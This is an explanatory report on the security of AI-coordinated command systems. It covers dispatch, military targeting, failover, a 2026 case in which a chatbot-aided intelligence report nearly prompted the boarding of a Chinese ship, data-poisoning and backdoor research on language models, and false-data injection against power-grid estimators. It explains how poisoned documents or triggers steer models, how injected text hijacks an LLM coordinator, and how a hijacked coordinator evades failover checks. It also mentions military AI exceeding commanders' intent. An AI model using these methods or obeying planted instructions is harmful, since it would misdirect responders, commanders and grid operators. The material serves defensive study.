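# Security of AI-coordinated command systems: hijacking, data spoofing, failover and single points of control

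## How an AI-coordinated command system works and where it can fail

An AI-coordinated command system combines people and software, including an AI model that takes in reports and sensor data, works out what should happen and who should do it, and sends orders to people, vehicles, software agents or weapons. Ambulance services, police control rooms and armed forces already run systems that do some of this, with people making part or all of the final decision. The security of such a system depends on ideas from two older disciplines, reliability engineering and computer security. Reliability engineers usually guard against broken parts by adding spares, but spares can be useless or even harmful against the opponents that computer security deals with, who want to make the system work for them.

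### The parts of the chain

An ambulance dispatch shows all the parts of a command system. A passer-by phones to say that a man has collapsed at a tram stop. The inputs are the caller's words, the phone's location, the ambulances' satellite positions, each crew's status and the traffic. The coordinator turns these inputs into a task, a suspected cardiac arrest with the highest priority, and assigns it to ambulance 12. The coordinator can be a human dispatcher, a conventional program or an AI model, and is often a mixture. The command channel carries the order, here over a data network to a screen in the vehicle, with voice radio as a backup. The crew are the executors, a term that covers any person, vehicle, agent or device that carries out the coordinator's orders. They send feedback to the coordinator by pressing one button when they set off and another when they arrive, and the vehicle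 transmits its position throughout.

The coordinator also uses feedback to make its next decision. If ambulance 12 shows as "at scene" while it is still waiting at a level crossing, the coordinator will treat the tram stop as covered and send nobody else. A defender therefore has to protect the crew's button presses as carefully as the original call. The service loses the use of one ambulance if a crew's screen fails, but it can lose the use of the whole fleet if the coordinator does.

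### What AI models do in such chains today

Emergency services vary widely in how much of the work they give to AI. Seattle's fire department used AI for more than two years to analyse medical 911 calls, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). United Hatzalah, a volunteer ambulance organisation in Israel, uses an algorithm's forecasts to choose where vehicles wait. The algorithm combines past emergencies with traffic, weather and demographic data to estimate where calls will come in the next 10 to 30 minutes, according to i24NEWS's *United Hatzalah deploys AI-powered ambulance network to predict medical emergencies*. The organisation itself puts the accuracy at about 90 percent.

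In Britain, a model now routes some calls to the police non-emergency number, 101, itself. The number receives 20 million calls a year, and about a fifth of them should go to another body, such as a local council or the power-cut helpline. The Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* describes a model that matches the caller's reason to a list of likely ones and redirects non-police matters before the caller joins a queue. The caller hears how the system has classified the call and must accept or reject that classification. Any doubtful call goes straight to the police. Fifteen forces piloted the system. The emergency number, 999, works as before.

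IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* reports that the city's AI agent answers only calls made within 200 metres of a crash already listed in the dispatch system. If the caller is reporting the same crash, the agent says it is already being dealt with and asks the caller to stay on the line only if they were involved or have new information. The agent handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single accident. The district audited every call in the trial and judged them all properly processed, but did not specify what "properly" meant. The agent's narrow role limits the harm from a wrong answer, but a single crash record now determines whether the next caller nearby reaches a person first. In *Smart dispatching*, a futures essay, police lieutenant Jamison says AI is "not quite" ready to take over all dispatch.

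Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is probably the military example with the fullest public description. It speeds up an older procedure, which Defense One (2026) describes. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, a weapons specialist matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and an operations staff uses the plan to write the orders to air units.

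Maven compresses at least some of those stages, and its parts closely match those of the ambulance chain. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone and satellite video with a yellow box, and human analysts check the labels. A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike. The user compares these options by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches its effect through the same sensor feeds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that adding Claude, a language model from Anthropic, in late 2024 allowed the system to review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

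The platform is already in wide use. Pentagon officials told a conference in September that its users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, and that it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That averages one target about every four minutes, but many teams work in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target. The reduction in staffing is perhaps more significant. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The smaller cell also has far fewer people who might notice that something looks wrong.

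Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets (Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system which advises a commander can shape a lethal decision without executing it. Klare cites a related worry from Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House that people may come to rely on the machine's recommendation until approval is a formality. Human approval is also a limited security check, because an officer whose whole picture of the battlefield comes from Maven can catch a foolish recommendation but has little means of telling when the picture itself is false.

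### Silence, false data and hijacking

Three things can go wrong at the centre of the ambulance service, and preparing for one may give the control room no protection against the others.

Suppose first that the coordinator stops responding. A server crashes, the dispatch screens freeze and ambulance 12 never gets its order. This is serious, but everybody in the room notices within a minute. A second machine can then take over, or dispatchers can go back to radio and paper cards. Working by radio is slower and covers fewer functions. Engineers call this kind of reduced service graceful degradation.

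Data spoofing means feeding a system false input that it accepts as genuine. If someone interferes with the satellite signal so that ambulance 12 appears two streets from the tram stop when it is really across the river, the coordinator will pick ambulance 12. The coordinator is working properly, and its choice is correct given the data it has. A second machine does not help, because it receives the same false position and makes the same choice. The control room can check the satellite position against other evidence, such as the vehicle's speed and last known position, or ask the crew by radio where they are.

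Input can also be false without anyone spoofing it. On 28 February 2026 a US cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed over 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary military assessment, as Klare recounts it, found that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. Whether AI played any part is unclear, and officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the more likely cause. The outdated map entry had the same effect as a planted one would have had, and a recent look at the building from a source independent of the map could have caught either.

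In a hijacking, the coordinator appears to work normally but issues orders that serve the attacker. Ambulances may reach one district a few minutes late, or a particular address may never get the nearest crew. Checks on the incoming data do not detect this, because the reported positions are right and the caller is genuine. Defence therefore requires a person or system outside the coordinator to compare its orders with what the facts called for. It also requires limits on what any single order can do and a way to remove the coordinator's authority. For example, the vehicle's own terminal could block any order that sends a crew away from a patient they are treating, and this limit would hold even if the attacker controlled every machine in the control room.

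False data and hijacking are harder to separate when the coordinator is a language model. A conventional program keeps its instructions apart from the data it processes, but a language model receives both as text, so a false report can hijack it by including an instruction. The two threats still need different defences. Even if a service verifies that a call is genuine, it may need to limit what the model is allowed to order after reading it.

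### How failover works

Failover is the automatic transfer of work from a failed component to a backup. NASA engineers were using the word by 1962. If a person starts the transfer, it is usually called a switchover.

During normal operation, the active coordinator sends a short, regular signal, called the heartbeat, to a standby machine over the network or a separate cable. The standby stays passive as long as the heartbeat arrives.

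The standby detects a failed coordinator by counting missed heartbeats, so designers must choose how many misses trigger a takeover. Suppose that the heartbeat comes once a second, that the network loses one in a hundred at random, and that the standby takes over after three misses in a row. The chance of three consecutive losses is one in a million, but there are 86,400 seconds in a day, so chance alone would trigger a needless takeover about every twelve days. Waiting for five misses would lengthen that interval to more than three hundred years, but would leave the system without a coordinator for two more seconds after a real crash. Needless takeovers are more frequent on real networks than this calculation suggests, because losses come in bursts.

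The standby then takes over and starts to issue orders, which the ambulances' terminals must accept as genuine. If the old coordinator was slow but still running, both machines are now active, and two crews may go to the tram stop while another patient waits. Engineers prevent this by fencing, which means revoking the old coordinator's authority so that executors no longer accept its orders.

The new coordinator also needs the old one's information on which calls are open, which crew has which job, and which orders went out in the last few seconds. Some of this is usually lost. Crews can replace what is missing by reporting their current job again when the new machine first contacts them.

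Returning the original machine to service, called failback, is the last step and isn't urgent. Technicians repair the machine and run it as the standby until its records match those of the active machine. They can then move the work back at a quiet time or leave it where it is. After an intrusion, they must first find out how the intruder got in, or they will restore the same vulnerability along with the machine.

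Failover time depends mostly on the type of standby. A hot standby is already running with a continuously updated copy of the state, so it can take over almost at once. A cold standby must first be started and loaded with the last saved state, which may take minutes or hours, with no service in the meantime. For reliability alone, a hot standby is the better choice wherever the service can afford one. But a hot standby copies whatever the active machine holds, so a false ambulance position or a corrupted record reaches it within moments, and an intruder on the shared network can reach it too. In that case, a cold standby with data from the day before may hold the only clean copy.

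In some designs, the system prepares the takeover but waits for a supervisor's approval before running it. This takes longer but guards against needless takeovers.

Designers must also decide what the system should do if no backup works. A system fails safe if it drops into a state where the failure itself does no harm, as when a railway signal turns red. An ambulance service has no such state, because patients suffer if it stops, so it must keep operating in some reduced form. For a weapon, holding fire is usually the safe state, though a unit under attack may disagree. The designer of an electric door lock has to decide whether a power cut should leave it shut, which keeps burglars out, or open, which lets people escape a fire, depending on which harm matters more. Attackers can exploit whichever choice a designer makes. They can easily halt a system that stops at the first sign of trouble,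 and a system that keeps running regardless may do so under their control.

### Why a hijacked coordinator defeats failover

Ordinary failover starts when the coordinator stops sending its heartbeat. A hijacked coordinator still sends one every second while it answers queries and assigns ambulances, so the standby, which checks only the heartbeat, stays passive.

The standby can test the coordinator more thoroughly by submitting an invented emergency every minute and comparing the answer with the expected one. This catches a coordinator that still sends heartbeats but has otherwise frozen, or one that returns nonsense. It will not catch a hijacked coordinator that mishandles only the calls the attacker cares about. Failover works in seconds because a missing heartbeat is simple evidence. Evidence of this kind of hijacking tends to come from crews who find an order odd or from response times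 that drift apart between districts, and it may take days to build up.

This problem can arise without an intruder. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) discuss "insubordination by algorithm", in which military AI goes beyond its commander's intent by doing something nobody programmed or foresaw. A coordinator that strayed in this way would pass a heartbeat test, just as a hijacked one does. The paper is an opinion essay and cites no recorded case. It recommends that AI support human commanders and never replace them.

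### Points of failure and points of control

A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops the whole system. A single point of control is a component or person whose capture gives command of the whole system. The coordinator is often both, but other parts of the ambulance service may be only one. If all orders pass through one radio mast, a lightning strike on the mast stops dispatch. An attacker who seizes the mast can also stop dispatch, but he cannot send his own orders if the terminals accept only those with a valid digital signature. A supervisor's password is the reverse. Dispatch continues if she forgets it, but anyone who steals it can command every vehicle she could.

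Running several coordinators makes a total outage less likely. If each is down one percent of the time and the outages are independent, three are all down together one millionth of the time. Outages are seldom fully independent, because identical software can fail everywhere at once (a common-cause failure). Extra coordinators also give an attacker more targets. If an attacker has a one percent chance of capturing any given coordinator, and the executors obey whichever one sends an order, the chance of capturing at least one of three is about three percent. Requiring a quorum, meaning that several coordinators must agree before an order counts, reduces this risk but gives up some of the availability that the copies provided.

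Maven's dependence on one language model shows the same trade-off outside the control room. Anthropic's Claude had supplied the platform's language functions. In 2026, after a dispute over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. CSIS reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, conceded that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and could not easily activate another inside classified networks. He promised that this would not happen again. A second supplier would remove that point of failure, but it would also add a second model that could distort what commanders see if it were corrupted, unless the platform compared the two models' outputs.

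In a failover pair, an attacker who has captured the standby can use the failover mechanism to take command. The standby is of no use to him while it stays passive, but if he can block the heartbeat for a few seconds, the standby takes over as designed, the executors accept its orders, and fencing shuts out the healthy coordinator.

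## A false intelligence report: the Chinese ship nearly boarded in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because a mistaken intelligence report led them to believe it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had written the report with the help of an AI chatbot that misidentified the cargo. CNN published the story on 18 September 2026, relying on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. No account of the case mentions an attacker, and the error appears to have been accidental. However, someone who wanted a confrontation between Washington and Beijing could have tried to cause the same error by planting false material where the chatbot would find it.

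### From the query to the aircraft

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and started with intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynetnews's account of CNN's report, the analyst gave this material to a chatbot, which combined open sources with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) from classified databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

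Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Aircraft were already flying and an armed team was getting ready to board when officials examined the evidence behind the report, found that a chatbot had supplied the identification, and called off the operation. Ynetnews attributes the account of the boarding preparations to all four of CNN's sources, while Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, attributes it to two.

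One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", though the second claim is that person's judgement. The Maritime Executive wrote that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident with China, but that the false report resulted only in some wasted effort.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It also could not tell whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, although a public chatbot cannot access classified databases unless somebody connects it to them or pastes the material in. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP account in The Straits Times, adds that CNN did not say where the ship was bound. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has said which checks the report passed before it reached the people planning the boarding.

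The accounts also don't explain why officials looked again when they did, which is perhaps the most important gap. The safeguards worked, though late, if a routine review caught the error, but they failed if the boarding was prevented only by luck, because one sceptical officer happened to ask a question. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, and Schuler reports that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI tools produce.

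### What the standard format removed

People reading a chatbot's answer on a screen have reason to be cautious, because they can see the question, the wording may be hedged, and most users know that chatbots make things up. But an intelligence report in standard form looks like the work of a trained analyst who has weighed the sources. The Maritime Executive describes this one as "formatted like any other", and officials learned of the chatbot's part in it only when they went back to the evidence.

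Rewriting can also change the claim. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which both food packers and uranium enrichment plants use. A chatbot might answer that the pumps could be consistent with enrichment. When the analyst asks for a formal report, the chatbot may shorten this to say that the ship carries enrichment components. This turns a possibility into a finding without new evidence, and a reader of the report cannot see where that happened. The real cargo is unknown, so it is also unknown whether the actual error happened this way or the chatbot invented the nuclear link.

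Intelligence services in NATO countries have long used a grading system to guard against this kind of loss. An analyst gives each source a letter from A to F for its reliability and each item a number from 1 to 6 for its credibility. A rumour from an unknown informant then keeps its poor grade however well someone writes it up. To assign these grades, the analyst must know which source supplied which item. If a chatbot blends a web page and an intercept into one paragraph, the analyst can't grade them separately unless the chatbot also returns the two originals.

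Time pressure makes it less likely that anyone will ask for them. According to Ynetnews, several veteran intelligence officials said AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to the tools may be more willing to trust them.

### How one false item becomes several

A commander with one alarming report will usually ask whether anything else supports it. The value of a second report depends on its source, and a small calculation shows how much.

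Suppose that one suspicious ship in a hundred carries nuclear components, and that a report of such cargo is ten times as likely when the cargo is there as when it is not. The odds before any report are 1 to 99, and each independent report multiplies them by ten. One report gives odds of 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. Three give 1,000 to 99, or about 91 percent. But if all three come from a single original item, the second and third add no evidence and the probability is still about 9 percent, so a commander who treats them as independent will wrongly put it at about 91 percent.

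Copies of this kind can arise without bad intent. For example, a shipping website publishes a rumour about a cargo. A port agent reads it and mentions it on the phone, and an intelligence service intercepts the call. A chatbot with access to both then finds that open sources and signals intelligence agree, which would normally count as strong evidence because the two kinds of source are so different. An analyst writes this up and the report enters a database. The next analyst's chatbot then retrieves the website's post, the call and the report, which all trace back to the same rumour.

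Language models make such copies harder to recognise because they paraphrase. Two newspapers that print the same agency story share whole sentences, which a simple program can match, but two AI summaries of that story may share none. This is a reason to keep provenance, the record of where information came from and what was done to it. The published accounts of the Chinese ship mention only one report and do not show that false corroboration played a part, but the report circulated within the US military, where other analysts and their tools could have used it.

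### The same route in an attacker's hands

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target*, a Lawfare article also carried by Homeland Security Newswire, that data is becoming a military target. They expect adversaries to keep attacking bases, ships and tanks, but also to attack what AI-supported decisions depend on: networks, data centres, undersea cables, and the data that AI systems learn from and analyse. A decision-support system generally works better with more data, so armed forces have a reason to mix their own intercepts and sensor returns with commercial and public material, but doing so also gives outsiders a way into the system. Their example of the risk is the Chinese ship, whose supposed cargo they describe as bound for Iran, a detail that AFP did not find in CNN's report.

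An adversary might be able to repeat the episode by planting false shipping records or news items in public sources, if the chatbot relied on them. This would not require breaking into a classified network. The adversary might want to provoke a boarding, or to make a real weapons shipment look like farm machinery.

A third possible aim is to make commanders doubt true reports. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in August that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information, Defense One reports. An analyst in his command had produced the false report that spring.

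There is some evidence that people already try to feed AI systems false material. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, a trade-press article, cites research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat its propaganda. Follow-up work found popular chatbots citing sites linked to the network. These findings concern public chatbots and do not show that any military system has taken in such material. But Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026*, from the law-of-war centre at West Point, warns that poisoned data rarely stays in one system, because civilian and military users mix, reuse and share the same datasets.

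The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, and that the difference lies in the consequences. That seems right for the ship incident. Forged documents misled intelligence services long before chatbots existed, but more people used to read a document before anyone acted on it.

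### Poisoning what a model looks up or learns from

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data or the sources it searches so that its outputs are wrong. The chatbot in the ship incident apparently searched its sources when the analyst asked, so documents planted there could have affected the answer immediately. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites an earlier experiment, PoisonedRAG, in which five malicious documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90 percent of the time. Such an attack may be easier when the question is about an obscure cargo ship, because few genuine documents about it compete with the planted ones.

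Poisoning the training data takes longer and is harder to trace. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, stresses that the user may never see the original manipulation, only its effects in a model's output much later. Researchers have mostly studied such poisoning through backdoors, which let a model behave normally until a particular piece of text, the trigger, appears in its input.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, by a team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more text. To test this, the team trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million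 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions, and each document taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 in models of every size, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned documents by clean text.

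They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training. In this case, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

Gibberish is a limited test, though, because an analyst would notice it and it is much easier to teach a model than a believable falsehood about a cargo. The largest model tested was also much smaller than today's leading systems. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

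Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same researchers, have since tested that in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1 percent of the training text poisoned and a trigger that could occur naturally on the target's machines, it worked for 13.1 percent of test prompts in the smallest model, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. With a rare trigger that the attacker would have to plant, the figure for the largest model was 10.5 percent. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so a single attempt works less often. Tests of ordinary ability did not reveal the backdoor.

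That experiment used about 100 million tokens (fragments of words) of poisoned text, compared with about 420,000 in the earlier experiment's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues still measured some effect at about 500,000 tokens, so the two results are compatible, but near-certain success required far more poisoned text.

An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often false comments posted on web pages would get through. About 3.4 percent of pages have comments, 71.9 percent of planted comments survive the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survive the developers' filters, which gives an overall chance of about 0.13 percent per page. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents,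 which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting.

Their results on whether the effect lasts are more reassuring. They poisoned models to favour one company over a rival. After instruction tuning (part of post-training), a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent of the bias, against about 40 percent in the smallest model. Hu and colleagues, however, found that larger models were more vulnerable. This difference may arise because clean training constantly pushes against a general bias but rarely affects a behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

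None of these experiments tested an intelligence tool. For a system like the one in the ship case, planting documents for the model to look up seems more practical than poisoning its training data, because the attacker can plant them during a crisis and choose the ship. Poisoned training data would have to be in place months earlier, before anyone knew which ship mattered.

### Defences and their cost in speed

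Armed forces want these systems because they are fast. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. Each defence adds back some of that time. Published measurements of the delay are hard to find, but its rough size can be estimated from how the defence works.

With **provenance labels**, the software gives every original item an identifier and attaches it to each sentence that depends on the item, including in every later summary. A commander holding three reports can then see if all three depend on the same web page, though a label does not show that the original item is true. The software has to attach the labels, because a model that writes its own citations can get them wrong. Automatic labelling should add seconds at most, while opening the originals to check that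 they support the sentence takes minutes. In the ship case, a label showing that a chatbot had made the identification might have prompted the check much earlier.

A digital signature lets the receiver verify, in a fraction of a second, who issued a document and that nobody has altered it since. The main drawback is coverage, since most of the public web is unsigned and so is intercepted speech. A service that accepts only signed material loses much of what makes open sources useful, and if it accepts unsigned material after manual review, each item has to wait for a person. Although signatures would expose a forged manifest, they would not have revealed that a chatbot had misread a genuine one.

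**Open and classified data can be kept in separate stores.** The analyst puts each question to both stores and compares the answers. This takes perhaps a few minutes more per question, and longer when the answers disagree. The model also misses connections it could find only by processing both kinds of material together. But the analyst knows which store the alarming claim came from, and planted web pages cannot affect the answer from the classified store. This protection fails if someone saves an unlabelled summary of open sources in the classified store.

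Cleaning the training data beforehand protects less than it seems to. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a data poison that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every sample. They recommend that developers also audit the finished model. An audit delays the model's release but adds no delay when an analyst asks it a question.

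One defence is to require a **check of the original evidence before force is used**. Such a check worked in 2026, whether by rule or by luck. Someone other than the report's author opens the manifest and the intercepts and works out independently what they support, without using the same chatbot. A person in the approval chain who reads only the finished report has not made this check. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that one of CNN's sources said there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

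The check might take an hour or two, and how much that delay matters depends on the target. A cargo ship at 14 knots travels 28 nautical miles in two hours, and aircraft can follow it throughout. The check need not delay the boarding at all if it begins when the preparations do, because the boarding team needs time to get ready anyway. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, so a commander facing one will be tempted to skip the check.

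However, a check before the use of force catches only false alarms. If planted data made a real weapons shipment look harmless, no aircraft would take off, so nobody would check the intelligence. To find such errors, analysts would have to re-examine a random sample of the ships the system had cleared. This would not delay any operation, but it would take up analysts' time, and the system was partly meant to reduce the number of analysts.

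## False sensor data: power grids and satellite navigation

Officials caught the error about the Chinese ship by going back to the evidence behind the report. A grid control room or an aircraft's navigation system has only a stream of readings from meters and receivers, with no manifest to recheck, and must respond within seconds. Engineers therefore design these systems to compare the readings with one another. If ten meters agree and an eleventh does not, the eleventh is probably faulty. This works well against faults because a broken instrument rarely produces a reading that fits all the others, but an attacker can choose false readings that do. A few lines of algebra show exactly when this is possible in a power grid.

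### How a control centre works out the state of a grid

Operators of a transmission grid need to know how much power is flowing on each high-voltage line to tell whether the grid would survive losing a line or a generator. Because meters are slightly inaccurate and some fail, a program called a state estimator uses all the readings to work out the condition of the grid that fits them best.

The unknowns are mainly voltage angles, which describe how far the alternating voltage at one substation runs ahead of the voltage at another. In the simplified model that Liu, Ning and Reiter used in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. With n unknowns and m meters, the model is

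z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknown angles, z the list of readings and e the list of meter errors. H is a matrix, a table of numbers with one row per meter and one column per unknown. Engineers calculate it from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. A grid normally has many more meters than unknowns, and the extra readings make checking possible.

The estimator looks for the angles x̂ whose predicted readings, Hx̂, come closest to the actual ones. It minimises the sum of the squared differences and gives accurate meters more weight. The solution is

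x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W holds the weights. The part of the readings that the estimate cannot explain, r = z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its length exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm. A low threshold catches smaller errors but produces more false alarms, so engineers usually decide how many false alarms they can accept and calculate the threshold from the known accuracy of the meters. After an alarm, a common method is to discard the reading with the largest residual and estimate again.

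### False readings that raise no alarm

Suppose an attacker adds a list of errors, a, to the readings. He first decides how far he wants to move the estimate, which is a list of changes c, and then sets a = Hc. In other words, he changes every reading by exactly the amount it would have changed if the grid itself had moved by c. The estimator now calculates

x̂ₐ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH cancels to one. The new residual is

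rₐ = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate is wrong by c, but the residual has not changed, so the false readings pass the test if the true ones did. Lowering the threshold would only add false alarms. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) adds that every entry of the residual stays the same, not just its length, so a search for the single most suspicious meter also finds nothing.

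A grid with three substations and three lines in a triangle is small enough to check by hand. If the angle at one substation is zero and the angles at the other two are x₁ and x₂, the meters on the three lines read x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂ in suitable units. The true values of x₁ and x₂ are 10 and 4, so the untampered readings are 10, 4 and 6. This example assumes that meter errors are typically about 0.3 and that the alarm sounds when the length of the residual exceeds 1. Untampered readings would trigger the alarm about once in a thousand estimates. The table leaves out the meter errors and treats the meters as equally accurate.

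| What the attacker changes | Readings | Estimate of x₁ and x₂ | Residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 4, 6 | 10 and 4 | 0, 0, 0 | No |
| First meter, by 3 | 13, 4, 6 | 12 and 5 | 1, −1, −1 | Yes |
| First and third meters, by 3 each | 13, 4, 9 | 13 and 4 | 0, 0, 0 | No |
| Third meter, by 3 | 10, 4, 9 | 11 and 3 | −1, 1, 1 | Yes |

The only check in this grid is that the third reading should equal the first minus the second. Changing only the first reading violates this check, because 13 minus 4 is 9 and the third meter still reads 6. The estimator spreads the discrepancy over all three meters, which gives a residual vector of length about 1.7 and triggers the alarm. But the three residuals are equally large, so operators can't tell which meter is wrong.

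When the attacker also raises the third reading to 9, the readings match a possible state of the grid. This is the case a = Hc with c = (3, 0). If the first line can safely carry 12 units, the operators will reduce its load for no reason. The attacker could also hide a real overload by shifting the readings the other way.

If the utility secures the meters for x₁ and x₂, the attacker can reach only the third. Any large change he makes there conflicts with the two secured readings, and the operators know which meter to distrust. He can still move the third reading by up to about 1.7 units without setting off the alarm, because changes of that size look like ordinary meter errors.

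### How many meters need protection

The general rule comes from *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba and colleagues, 2010), which showed that, in the linear model, protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A basic set has just enough measurements to calculate every unknown, so it contains exactly n measurements, where n is the number of unknowns.

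To stay hidden, the attacker must leave every protected reading as it is, so the change c that he wants must not affect any of them. If the protected readings determine all the unknowns, only c = 0 meets this condition, so he can change nothing. If they leave some unknown undetermined, he can change that unknown and adjust the unprotected meters to match. The choice of meters therefore matters as much as their number, because a utility that secured n meters in one district could leave another district open to attack.

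One of the standard test grids that Liu and colleagues used has 300 substations and 1,122 meters. It has 299 unknown angles, so its owner would have to protect at least 299 meters, a little over a quarter of the total. But in simulations on this grid, an attacker who controlled ten meters could in most cases put a chosen error into the estimate of one chosen angle. At the weakest point of each test grid, four meters were enough to cause some undetected error. An attacker who could not choose which meters to control did worse. With a random 30 percent of them, he succeeded about 60 percent of the time in the 300-substation grid and about 10 percent of the time in a 118-substation grid.

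These results come from simulations with the linear model, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack has demanding requirements. The attacker must know H, which utilities usually keep secret, although maps and satellite photographs reveal part of it. The attacker must also alter the readings before the estimator uses them. Many control centres use the full nonlinear equations, which an attack based on the linear approximation will not match exactly.

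Researchers have also trained neural networks to detect attacks that the residual test misses. The residual test checks one set of readings at a time, whereas a network trained on past readings can also check whether the estimated state is likely for the hour or follows plausibly from the state a minute earlier. *PowerFDNet* (2022) describes a deep-learning detector for the nonlinear model. A detector that uses past readings might detect the jump from 10 to 13 in the small grid, but it would be less likely to detect an attack that imitated an ordinary evening rise in demand. It is unclear how much learned detectors had added in working control rooms by 2026. They seem most useful for meters that a utility cannot afford to secure, because protecting the right meters rules out the undetectable attack within the model, while a detector gives only a probability.

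Bobba and colleagues also considered measuring some of the unknowns independently. Utilities can do this with phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly. To compare angles at distant substations, the units need very closely synchronized clocks, and they usually get their time from GPS. In a 50-hertz grid, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 18 degrees. A utility that adds these units as a check on its meters also has to protect the satellite time signal they use.

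### How a false satellite signal shifts position and time

A satellite navigation receiver also solves equations for four unknowns: its position in three dimensions and the error of its own clock. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance, and four satellites give it enough equations to solve for the four unknowns. An error of one microsecond in a travel time changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

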